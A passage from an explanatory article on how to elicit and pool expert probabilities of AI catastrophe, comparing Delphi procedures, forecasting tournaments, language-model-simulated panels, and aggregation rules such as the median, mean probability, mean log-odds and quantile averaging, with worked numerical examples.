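The groups' final medians on extinction still differed eightfold after the debates, though they don't show how far each group had moved. The teams' written arguments explain some of the gap. Sceptics argued that people in remote places would be hard to reach and that humans would defend themselves. More worried participants replied that an AI would need to succeed only once and might have many ways to attack.

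A follow-up survey asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so the two groups disagreed mostly about what such an AI would do and much less about when it would arrive. An organiser can learn more from a conditional question like this than from another round of the original one.

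The tournament also shows how a scoring rule can remove dissent. On long-range questions, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, much as Karger and colleagues had recommended. The top fifth of experts at this task had a median of 0.24% for extinction, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Giving them more weight would cut the experts' tail estimate by a factor of about twelve. Hadshar notes that they may be better forecasters in general, but there were only five of them. The superforecasters' advantage on this measure came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often talk to one another.

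The Institute's next attempt was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues describe it in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The 22 participants were either sceptics, most of them superforecasters, or experts concerned about AI. At the start, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.1% and the concerned group's was 25%, the two figures Lohn cites. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but the researchers expected one of the best of these to close only about 5% of the gap.

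If two groups still disagree after extensive discussion, misunderstanding is unlikely to be the reason. If the same groups agreed after three short Delphi rounds, the organiser should suspect that the procedure produced the agreement.

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers, and they don't show that either side should have deferred to the other. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of these questions. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate overall, but the experts did better on AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters.

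The superforecasters were closer on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while their median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts seem to have expected faster technical change than the superforecasters in both fields, which was right for AI but not for hydrogen.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a similar result for AI. In an experiment, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins, and still did so in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved.

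This is a reason to take experts seriously on how fast AI will advance, but a weaker reason to take them seriously on whether advanced AI will kill people. In the tournament, the correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk was close to zero, so an organiser who wants to discount one camp's tail estimate needs another justification.

### Procedures that keep dissent

The simplest remedy is to show participants the whole distribution of answers. A histogram does this if it has a logarithmic axis, so that small probabilities don't all fall into one bar. Dalkey suggested instead telling participants only their own percentile, such as "higher than 90% of the panel". This would show them how unusual their estimate was without giving them a median to aim for.

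Organisers should ask every panellist for reasons, and circulate the arguments for low estimates together with those for high ones. Dalkey's experiments found no gain in accuracy from feeding back reasons. But they used almanac questions, which leave little to argue about, whereas a forecast of AI catastrophe rests almost entirely on arguments. Even if reading the reasons doesn't make the panel more accurate, organisers can use them to see why people changed their answers.

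Reading other people's reasons takes time, and experts who feel overloaded may leave. Belton and colleagues tested this with 252 online participants, who answered ten yes-or-no forecasting questions and then read between six and 18 other answers with reasons. In every group, two thirds of those answers contradicted the participant's own. Participants in larger groups, of up to 19 people, did not find the task harder. In groups of 19, they rated it about seven points more demanding on a 100-point scale when the reasons were varied than when they were repetitive. The study did not measure whether dissenters kept their views, but it suggests that organisers could divide a large panel into groups of fewer than 20 and show every comment instead of a summary.

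When experts drop out, the organisers can compare their first-round answers with those of the experts who stayed, and publish the mean with and without the dropouts. They can also end the study when answers stop changing, whether or not the experts agree. Belton and colleagues call stable disagreement a "stable dissensus" and treat it as a legitimate end to a Delphi study.

In a policy Delphi, a version of the method that Murray Turoff proposed in 1970, the organisers try to bring out the strongest opposing positions on an issue rather than reach agreement. This suits a question such as whether to pause AI development, where people disagree about values as well as facts, but it is less useful to someone who needs a probability.

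The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) produces probabilities. Experts study the question and answer privately, see and discuss one another's answers, and then answer privately again. The organisers combine the second answers mathematically, so the experts don't have to reach consensus. The discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up differences in wording.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use IDEA in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to estimate the harm AI could do in areas such as cyberattacks. They break each scenario into steps and ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each quantity. They turn the answers into probability distributions and draw thousands of random samples across experts and steps. If each draw picks an expert at random, a lone dissenter on a panel of ten will determine about a tenth of the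 results, which preserves the tail. If an analyst first took the median of the ten answers to limit the effect of outliers, the dissenting estimate would be lost, even if the discussion had followed IDEA exactly.

Preserving the disagreement within one panel may not be enough. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) re-examines an earlier study by Murray and others in which two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated how likely an attacker with AI help was to develop working malware. The two panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, which a survey with only one panel would not have revealed. Organisers who have the resources should therefore run two panels that don't see each other's answers.

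### Panels made of language models

Simulating expert panels is a cheap way to get more of them. Lorenz and Fritz gave language models the roles of five experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and had another model summarise the answers between rounds. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced. In a single round without feedback, the panels predicted how well AI agents had done on three cybersecurity benchmarks, with average errors between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points for those two models.

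In a replication of a study on ransomware, simulated experts lost most of their disagreement after feedback. Estimates from different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question in the first round and by only 0.5 after feedback. The researchers' measure of spread within a panel fell from 0.73 to 0.55 for the human experts, from 0.49 to 0.19 for Claude's panel and from 0.10 to 0.08 for GPT's. The drop for GPT was small because its panel had started with so little disagreement.

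Using different models preserves more variety in the estimates. When two models played the same role, their estimates differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. But each model had its own panel and neither received the other's answers, so this result doesn't show that their disagreement would survive a shared discussion. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the differences between models, not by the final spread. Most success rates in their tests were well above 1%, so the tests provide little evidence about how simulated panels treat a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe.

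An organiser who looks only for consensus could miss a shared mistake like the one in the ransomware study. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel misread it and started from the product of the two numbers, $165,000. A median would have reflected their mistake. Lorenz and Fritz found it by reading the models' reasoning. When they reworded the question, GPT's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

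## Choosing a median, a mean probability or a mean of log-odds

Once the last round is over, the organisers pool the panel's final probabilities. Most of the AI surveys described so far publish a median forecast or a mean probability. Forecasters often recommend a third rule, the mean log-odds, which puts every probability on the log-odds scale, takes the average there and turns the result back into a probability. For n experts who answer p₁ to pₙ, the formulas are:

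median forecast = the middle value when p₁, …, pₙ stand in order

mean probability = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n

mean log-odds = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where L is the average of ln(p / (1 − p)) over the n experts

In the ten-expert panel, an answer of 0.1% has log-odds of −6.91 and the dissenter's 50% has log-odds of 0, so:

L = (9 × −6.91 + 0) / 10 = −6.22

That converts back to 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for the median and 5.09% for the mean. Multiplying the ten odds together and taking the tenth root gives the same result, which is why many people call this rule the geometric mean of odds. The table applies all three rules to variations on the panel.

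| Answers of the ten experts | Median forecast | Mean log-odds | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine say 0.1%, one says 50% | 0.1% | 0.20% | 5.09% |
| Nine say 0.1%, one says 99% | 0.1% | 0.32% | 9.99% |
| Nine say 0.01%, one says 50% | 0.01% | 0.025% | 5.009% |
| Six say 0.1%, four say 50% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 20.06% |
| Four say 0.1%, six say 50% | 50% | 5.9% | 30.04% |

The dissenter's 50% doubles the mean log-odds from 0.1% to 0.2%, but it multiplies the mean probability by 51. The majority has more influence on the mean log-odds, which falls to an eighth of its old value when the nine cut their estimates tenfold, while the mean probability hardly changes. In the last row, six of the ten experts say 50%, but the mean log-odds is still only 5.9% because the other four say 0.1%, which is far below 50% on the log-odds scale.

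### What each rule assumes

The mean probability suits a reader who considers each of the ten experts equally likely to be right. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a simple model of this, in which one expert gives good probabilities that take account of everything known, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which expert is the good one, even after seeing the answers. The mean also suits a reader who wants an expected loss. If the size of the harm is fixed, multiplying it by the mean probability gives the average of the ten experts' expected losses. This isn't generally true of the other two rules.

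The first argument for the mean log-odds is that it gives the same result whether shared evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose all ten experts learn of a warning sign and agree that it is ten times as likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. As in Neyman's disease example, this raises the nine from 0.1% to 0.99% and the dissenter from 50% to 91%. Pooling the new answers by mean log-odds gives 1.96%, as does updating the old pooled figure of 0.2%. With the mean probability, the order matters, because the new answers average 10% but updating the old mean of 5.09% gives 35%.

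Defenders of the mean can reasonably reply that the warning sign is also evidence about the experts. The dissenter thought such a sign much more likely than the others did, so its appearance should raise the dissenter's weight. By Bayes' rule, the weight goes from 10% to 38%. Averaging the new answers with the new weights gives 35%, so the two calculations agree again. The mean therefore passes the test if the organiser updates the weights, and an organiser who keeps them equal ignores some of what the panel has learned.

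None of the three rules adds up independent evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who both start at 50%, find separate evidence against a claim, and end at 25%. Each piece of evidence cuts the odds to a third, so together they cut the odds from 1:1 to 1:9, a probability of 10%. If both experts had instead started at 10% and risen to 25%, their combined evidence would support 50%. All three rules give 25% in both cases. Averaging therefore works best for experts who have mostly seen the same evidence but interpret it differently. This probably describes a panel on AI catastrophe, although staff at AI companies may know things that the others don't.

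With the mean log-odds, one expert who answers 0% can veto the event, unless the analyst replaces the zero with some small number. The choice of that number can matter a great deal. Suppose nine experts say 10% and one says 0%:

| Number that replaces the zero | Mean log-odds | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| 1 in a million | 3.4% | 9.0% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.87% | 9.0% |

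An expert who answered 0% probably had none of these replacement values in mind, yet the analyst's choice among them changes the result more than sevenfold. When several percent of the answers are zeros, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a published mean of log-odds is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the replacement value.

The median requires the fewest assumptions. It tolerates careless or strategic answers as long as they come from well under half of the panel, and it can be computed even when some experts answer zero. With an odd number of experts, the median is the same person's answer in percentages, odds or log-odds, so the analyst can't pick a scale to get a convenient result. But the median isn't linked to any decision. A government that knows half the panel is below 0.1% still doesn't know how much to worry about the other half's answers.

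### Whether to buy a precaution

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would cost 100 units. A government that wants to minimise its expected costs should buy the precaution if the probability of the catastrophe is above 1%, because the expected loss is then more than 1 unit.

| Rule | Pooled probability | Expected loss | Buy the precaution? | Smallest loss that would justify it |
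|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 0.1% | 0.1 | No | 1,000 |
| Mean log-odds | 0.2% | 0.2 | No | About 500 |
| Mean probability | 5.09% | 5.09 | Yes | About 20 |

The government would buy the precaution only if it used the mean probability. With a loss of 700 units instead of 100, it would also buy if it used the mean log-odds, but still not if it used the median.

Critics of the mean object that one person has set the policy here. Nine of the ten experts think the precaution is a waste of money, and the government buys it anyway. The tenth expert said 50%, but any answer above 9.1% would have brought the mean over 1%. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrates the objection with a lottery. Nine people say that a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and the tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, so a buyer who trusted it would think the tickets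 were a bargain.

Another commenter replied with a case in which the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the probability of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine look at the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks up the sequence in a database, finds that every known variant of the COVID-19 virus contains it, and says 1 in 10. The numbers are the same as in the lottery example. No formula that uses only the numbers can give the right answer in both cases, so organisers have to find out why the outlier disagrees.

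A reader who gives the dissenter less than a one-in-ten chance of being right should still want the government to buy the precaution, unless that chance is below 1.8%. At 1.8%, the combined probability is about 1% (1.8% × 50% plus 98.2% × 0.1%), the point at which the precaution becomes worth buying. Anyone who says that the dissenter shouldn't set the policy has to be more than 98% sure that the dissenter is wrong. That confidence is easy to justify about a lottery ticket, but justifying it about whether advanced AI will remain under human control would take a very good argument.

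The reply is weaker if experts answer strategically. If 99 people on a panel of 100 say 0.1% and one campaigner says 99%, the mean rises to 1.09% and the government buys the precaution. Checking the reasons for extreme answers helps, but a determined campaigner can supply a reason.

The mean log-odds has the same weakness in the other direction. If nine experts say 10% and one says 1 in a trillion, the mean log-odds corresponds to a probability of 0.87%, so the government turns down a precaution that nine of its ten advisers think is worth ten times its price. A single answer can move the mean probability of ten experts by at most ten percentage points, as *Average probabilities, not log odds* notes in general terms, but it can move the mean log-odds by any amount. People who dislike the mean probability because outliers sway it too much should therefore prefer the median, or a mean that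 leaves out the highest and lowest answers, over the mean log-odds.

### Splitting a catastrophe into causes

Survey organisers often divide catastrophe into causes and ask about each. This can change the total when they combine the answers using the median or the mean of log-odds. Suppose three experts each worry about a different cause, and at most one of the three can happen. Each expert gives 10% to their own cause and 0.1% to each of the other two, so all three put the total at 10.2%.

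| Rule | Pooled probability of each route | Sum of the three routes | Pooled answer to a single question about any catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 0.1% | 0.3% | 10.2% |
| Mean log-odds | 0.48% | 1.4% | 10.2% |
| Mean probability | 3.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

The experts agree on the overall risk, but adding up the medians would give a figure 34 times too low. This could easily happen with AI, where one specialist fears engineered viruses, another fears a loss of control, and each finds the other's scenario far-fetched.

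*Average probabilities, not log odds* treats this failure as decisive against the mean log-odds. Its example has three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and three experts who each give a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. By symmetry, each outcome should get a third. The mean log-odds gives each 32.5%, a total of 97.5%. Several commenters answered that an analyst can scale the three figures up to total 100%. The author replied that the pooled probability of the first outcome would then depend on whether the organisers had also asked about the other two, and it is hard to see why it should.

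Scaling also does little in the tail example. If the analyst includes "no catastrophe", to which every expert gives 89.8%, and scales all four figures to add to 100%, the total for catastrophe rises only from 1.4% to 1.6%. It is better to add up each expert's probabilities for the causes before pooling, which gives 10.2% with any of the rules. An organiser who also wants to publish a pooled figure for each cause should use the mean, or warn readers not to add the figures up.

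### Records on questions with known answers

Supporters of log-odds say that the choice is an empirical question, and that the mean probability has been the least accurate of the three. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the average Brier score (the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better) was 0.130 for the mean of log-odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean probability. The order was the same with a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

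Those differences are small, and giving recent forecasts more weight had a larger effect. It improved the mean's Brier score from 0.138 to 0.122, which is better than the score of the unweighted mean log-odds. The test also provides little evidence about tail scenarios, because it used only forecasts between 1% and 99%. Metaculus users tended to overestimate how often events would happen, which favours any rule that produces lower numbers. The geometric mean of the raw probabilities, which is lower than the mean log-odds and treats "yes" and "no" inconsistently, got the best Brier score of the simple rules, at 0.128. Nobody can check whether experts on AI also overestimate the probability of catastrophe.

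A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* used a simulation to explain why averaging log-odds might work better. The simulated experts watch the same stream of evidence about an event whose probability starts at 50%, but each stops at a random moment and reports the current probability. Those who stop later know more, and their probabilities are on average closer to 0% or 100%. The mean log-odds gives these extreme answers more weight, and it beat the mean probability across a wide range of settings. The gap grew as the evidence became more volatile.

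In the simulation, an extreme answer is a sign of knowledge because everyone starts at 50%. The essay has an example in which the opposite is true. One person says every sequence of 20 coin flips is equally likely, which gives each sequence a probability of about one in a million. Another gives one particular sequence a probability of 10%. The one-in-a-million answer is more extreme but requires no special knowledge, while the person who says 10% is claiming to know something remarkable about the coin.

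Disagreement over the pooling rule is partly disagreement about AI, because the better rule depends on the panel's natural starting point for the probability of extinction. If that starting point is very low, because almost nothing has ever threatened to kill everyone, the nine experts who say 0.1% may have hardly moved from it, while the dissenter claims to have strong evidence. The mean log-odds would then favour the people who have learned least. If the starting point is nearer 50%, because humanity has never shared the planet with something more capable than itself, the nine need strong evidence, and the mean log-odds rightly gives their answers more weight.

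Neyman and a colleague have also shown that each rule suits a particular way of scoring forecasts. Suppose one expert says 1% and another says 50%. An organiser could pick one of the two at random and publish that answer. Publishing the mean, 25.5%, instead improves the expected Brier score by 0.06 whether or not the event happens, and no other number guarantees as large an improvement. On the logarithmic score, the mean log-odds, equivalent to 9.1%, gives the largest guaranteed improvement, 0.26. The difference between 0.01% and 1% is large on the logarithmic score but trivial on the Brier score, so an organiser who wants to distinguish small probabilities has a reason to prefer log-odds. But a government that multiplies the pooled figure by a loss still has reason to average probabilities.

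### Chains of uncertain steps

The choice of average also matters when one analyst combines uncertain estimates of several steps. Froolow wrote *Dissolving AI Risk* in 2022 for a contest on AI risk held by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation. Froolow argued that "means are misleading" when a risk depends on a chain of conditional probabilities, each uncertain by orders of magnitude. Froolow's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%, and the essay concluded that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

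A small example shows how this works. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, and for each step the analyst thinks the probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. This gives five possible levels of risk:

| Steps with a 90% probability | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 65.6% |
| 3 | 4 in 16 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 6 in 16 | 0.81% |
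| 1 | 4 in 16 | 0.09% |
| 0 | 1 in 16 | 0.01% |

The mean risk is 6.25%, the median is 0.81%, and the mean of the log-odds, converted back to a probability, is 0.88%. One unlikely step is enough to make the whole chain unlikely, so most cases are fairly safe. About two thirds of the mean comes from the one case in 16 where every step is likely. Froolow is right that the mean alone doesn't show this. A planner who knew the risk in every case would want to find out which case is the real one before spending a lot of money.

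But if the planner has to decide now, the probability of catastrophe is 6.25%. Only one of the five cases is real and the planner doesn't know which, so the model with one unknown correct expert fits. Using the mean log-odds instead would lower the estimate sevenfold without any new information, and would reverse the decision about the precaution that costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 100. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* made a similar point, asking what could justify taking a geometric mean over possible worlds. Another commenter considered the geometric mean of odds a good default for pooling the forecasts of equally informed people, with a number of exceptions, and mentioned objections from the philosopher Toby Ord.

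The problem with the geometric mean is easier to see with a bridge. Suppose one engineer says it has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and another says one in a billion. Averaging their log-odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of their odds, gives a probability of about 1 in 32,000, low enough for most people to drive across. Averaging their probabilities gives 25%. Most people who had heard both engineers would refuse to cross, and they would be right unless they had a strong reason to dismiss the first one.

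The example with four steps also assumes that the steps are independent. If the same fact about AI makes all of them likely or all of them unlikely, the overall probability is either 65.6% or 0.01%, and the mean rises to 32.8%. So the shape of the distribution that Froolow wants readers to look at depends on an assumption about how the steps are related, as well as on the estimates.

### Surveys of AI researchers

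In the best-known surveys of AI researchers, the median and the mean can be far apart. In the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked each of 2,637 respondents one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment."

| Stated cause | Respondents | Median forecast | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
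| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The mean was two to three times the median because a large minority gave much higher answers. With the first wording, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents answered 19% or more.

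Even the lowest figure in the table would justify the precaution that costs 1 unit. The choice of aggregation rule matters for more expensive precautions. If the precaution cost 10 units, a government that used the first question's mean of 16.2% would buy it, but one that used the median of 5% wouldn't.

No aggregation rule can correct for the effect of the wording. Extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI is one case of extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances, so it can't be more likely. Yet its median estimate was twice as high, and its mean was higher too. Different people answered the two questions, but the groups were large enough that this is unlikely to explain the difference in medians. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

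AI Impacts defends the result as robust, because each respondent also answered a broader question about "extremely bad" outcomes of advanced AI, and all four versions had medians of 5% or 10%. That is a fair reply to the objection that the result depends on a single odd question. But a median can miss changes in opinion. Between 2022 and 2023, the median for the broader question stayed the same, while the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Some of this drop may be due to the change in the panel, since the 2023 round drew on six publication venues and the 2022 round on only two.

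Who answers a survey can matter more than how the answers are pooled. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports an audience's answers to a question adapted from the first one in the table. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. These two summaries agree closely, and both are far above any summary of the researchers' survey. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the audience having chosen to attend, but also mentions changes to the question, the use of bands instead of free answers, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. Self-selection could also affect the researchers' survey, on a smaller scale, because 15% of the people invited took it. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities, and such people may have been more willing to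 take part.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those questioned in the newest survey of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Like a median, a majority can't be changed by one extreme respondent, but it doesn't show how strongly anyone holds their view. A researcher may want a slowdown because extinction seems likely, because even a 1% chance of it seems intolerable, or for reasons unrelated to extinction. The result therefore isn't evidence that the median of 5% has gone up.

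### The median expert in 2026

The most recent probabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In Wave 9, held in May and June 2026, its members gave forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

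| Catastrophe by | Median forecast, slow progress | Median forecast, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. The 2030 increase is easy to miss in percentage points because it is less than one point.

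The two columns can be combined into a rough overall probability, using weights from an earlier wave. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk with moderate progress lies between the other two, the overall probability of a catastrophe is between 0.3% and 0.7% by 2030, and between 1.9% and 3.9% by 2050. A commenter on the announcement thinks the Institute misreported the weights, and combining medians in this way is a more serious problem.

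By the law of total probability, one person's overall probability of catastrophe must be the average of their probabilities in each scenario, weighted by how likely each scenario is. A panel's medians need not obey this law. Suppose three experts agree that slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities and are equally likely. The first gives catastrophe a 10% probability if progress is rapid and 0.1% if it is slow. The second gives the same two numbers the other way round, perhaps because armies would rely on flawed systems for longer if progress were slow. The third says 0.1% for both. The median is 0.1% in each scenario, but the first two experts' overall probability is 5.05%, so the median overall probability is also 5.05%, about 50 times as high. This can happen even though each expert is consistent, because a different person may be in the middle for each question. The phrase "the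 median expert" can therefore mislead, since it suggests one person with a consistent set of views.

The mean can fail here too if the analyst multiplies averages. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 90% chance of happening and a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe if it happens, while another gives 10% and 0%. The averages are 50% and 10%, which multiply to 5%. But the first expert's figures imply an 18% chance of rapid progress followed by catastrophe and the second's imply 0%, which average 9%. The analyst should multiply each expert's figures first, then average the products. Better still, the survey can ask for the overall probability directly and check each person's answers for consistency.

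The same caution applies to ratios. With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and the risk from AI at 10%. Dividing the medians suggests that AI accounts for two thirds of the total. The Institute instead calculated each respondent's ratio and took the median, which was also 67%. The agreement is reassuring, but the two methods can give different results, so Wave 9 is a good model for reporting ratios.

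### Why 1% and 21.5% can both describe 2030

Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert's estimate for 2030 is 1%, far below the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. The studies differ in threshold, panel, format and aggregation rule, and other results suggest roughly how much each difference matters.

The threshold probably matters most. Wave 9 also included a question on a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the probability of one by 2050 at 62%. Given that such an event happens, the panel put the chance of it coming by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying these medians gives about 15%, which is only approximate but close to the Delphi figure. The comparison overstates the effect of the threshold, because an event that kills 50 people would be only level 3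 on the Delphi scale. Still, the same kind of panel's estimate rose from 1% to about 15% with a lower threshold and the same aggregation rule.

The panels also made different assumptions. The Delphi experts assumed that nobody would add AI-specific safeguards, while the Institute's experts assumed a certain speed of progress and could expect governments to react. Some of the Institute's experts predicted in their written reasons that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The Delphi experts also rated only risks they claimed to know about, so people who work on dangerous capabilities may have influenced the Delphi figure more than they would have on a general panel.

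The Delphi study asked participants to divide probability among five options, which could have pulled low estimates up towards an even split of 20% each. The Institute's experts did not answer in this format, so it could not have raised their estimates.

That leaves the aggregation rule as a possible explanation, since the Delphi figure is a mean and the Wave 9 figure is a median. If the mean in Wave 9 were two to three times the median, as in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, it would be 2% to 3%. The ratio could be larger for a smaller probability, because a few high answers would raise the mean by a larger factor. But about 42% of the panel would have to answer 50% to bring the mean to 21.5% if everyone else answered 1%, so the rule alone is unlikely to explain the gap. An analyst could measure how much of the gap it explains by comparing the published Delphi mean with the median probability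 of level 5 in the study's public data.

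## Combining full distributions for dates and damages

Some survey questions ask for a date or an amount, such as the year in which AI will match human professionals or the damage it will do by 2030. A complete answer is a probability distribution over all the possible years or amounts. For a date, this can be drawn as a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. Central banks and other forecasters now routinely publish full distributions, according to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026). Experts on AI usually give only three points, such as the years by which they think an event is 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have happened, and the analyst fits a curve to them.

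Analysts can average the curves in two basic ways. In probability averaging, the analyst takes the mean of the experts' probabilities for each year. In quantile averaging, the analyst takes the mean of the years the experts give for each percentile. If one expert sees a 5% chance of the event by 2028 and another sees a 5% chance by 2048, the pooled curve reaches 5% in 2038. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, describes probability averaging as vertical and quantile averaging as horizontal, which are the directions of averaging on a chart with the years along the bottom.

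### Two experts who barely overlap

Suppose two experts each give a bell curve for the year when AI will be able to do any office job. The early expert thinks current methods will soon get there, and centres the curve on 2035 with a standard deviation of 4 years. The late expert thinks it will take breakthroughs that nobody has made yet, and centres the curve on 2065 with a standard deviation of 10 years.

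| | Early expert | Late expert | Probability averaging | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 2028 | 2049 | 2030 | 2038 |
| Median | 2035 | 2065 | 2044 | 2050 |
| 95th percentile | 2042 | 2081 | 2078 | 2062 |
| Chance before 2030 | 10.6% | 0.02% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Chance between 2045 and 2055 | 0.6% | 14% | 7% | 52% |
| Chance after 2075 | 0% | 16% | 7.9% | 0.02% |

Both pooled curves have a mean of 2050, but they have very different shapes. Probability averaging gives two humps, one near 2035 and one near 2065, and keeps half of the probability in each expert's tail. Quantile averaging gives a single hump centred on 2050, with a standard deviation of 7 years. It puts more than half of the probability on a decade that both experts consider unlikely, and almost none on very early or very late arrival. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows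 the same contrast with another pair of bell curves.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives a starker example. One expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Quantile averaging gives a 90% range from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and overlaps neither. The paper calls quantile averaging "a very common and rather severe mistake".

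Quantile averaging works well when experts disagree mainly because each has made a different random error. Suppose 100 economists forecast inflation with bell curves that have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the centres of the curves scatter around the true figure with the same standard deviation, so each economist is about as uncertain as they should be. Probability averaging adds the scatter to the uncertainty, which gives the pooled curve a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Quantile averaging keeps it at 1 point, which is still wider than necessary because the errors in the centres largely cancel out.

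Real economic forecasts support this. In *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler tested both methods on forecasts of growth and inflation. Quantile averaging did better whether the probability average was overconfident or underconfident. But *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* reports the opposite for 49 panels of experts in other fields. A statistical test rejected the accuracy of the quantile average in 28 panels and that of the probability average in only two.

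The two results are probably compatible. Economists repeatedly forecast the same few figures, so their curves tend to overlap, while Cooke and colleagues say that non-overlapping ranges are not uncommon on their panels. Disagreement about AI is often like the one between the early and late experts. One of them may be right about whether current methods are enough, but there is little reason to expect the truth to lie halfway between them.

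*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes averaging at an angle between vertical and horizontal. It warns that horizontal (quantile) averaging can produce overconfident forecasts if the individual experts are overconfident. An analyst would need a record of past forecasts to choose the angle well, but no such record exists for unprecedented events.

### Damages and the choice of scale

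With damages, the result of quantile averaging also depends on whether the analyst averages dollars or their logarithms. Suppose one expert's median for the damage from AI by 2030 is $1 billion and another's is $1 trillion. Each expert is 68% sure that the damage will be within a factor of ten of their median, and their curves are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. The table gives exceedance probabilities, which are the chances that the damage will be at least a given amount.

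| | At least $100 billion | At least $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with a median of $1 billion | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Expert with a median of $1 trillion | 84% | 16% |
| Probability averaging | 43% | 7.9% |
| Quantile averaging in dollars | 76% | 9.7% |
| Quantile averaging in logarithms | 31% | 0.6% |

When quantile averaging is done in dollars, the larger estimate dominates every percentile, so a loss of $10 trillion comes out more likely than under probability averaging. When it is done in logarithms, the same loss comes out 13 times less likely than under probability averaging. Probability averaging gives the same result on both scales, but an organiser who uses quantile averaging for damages should announce the scale before seeing the answers.

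### Medians and trimmed pools

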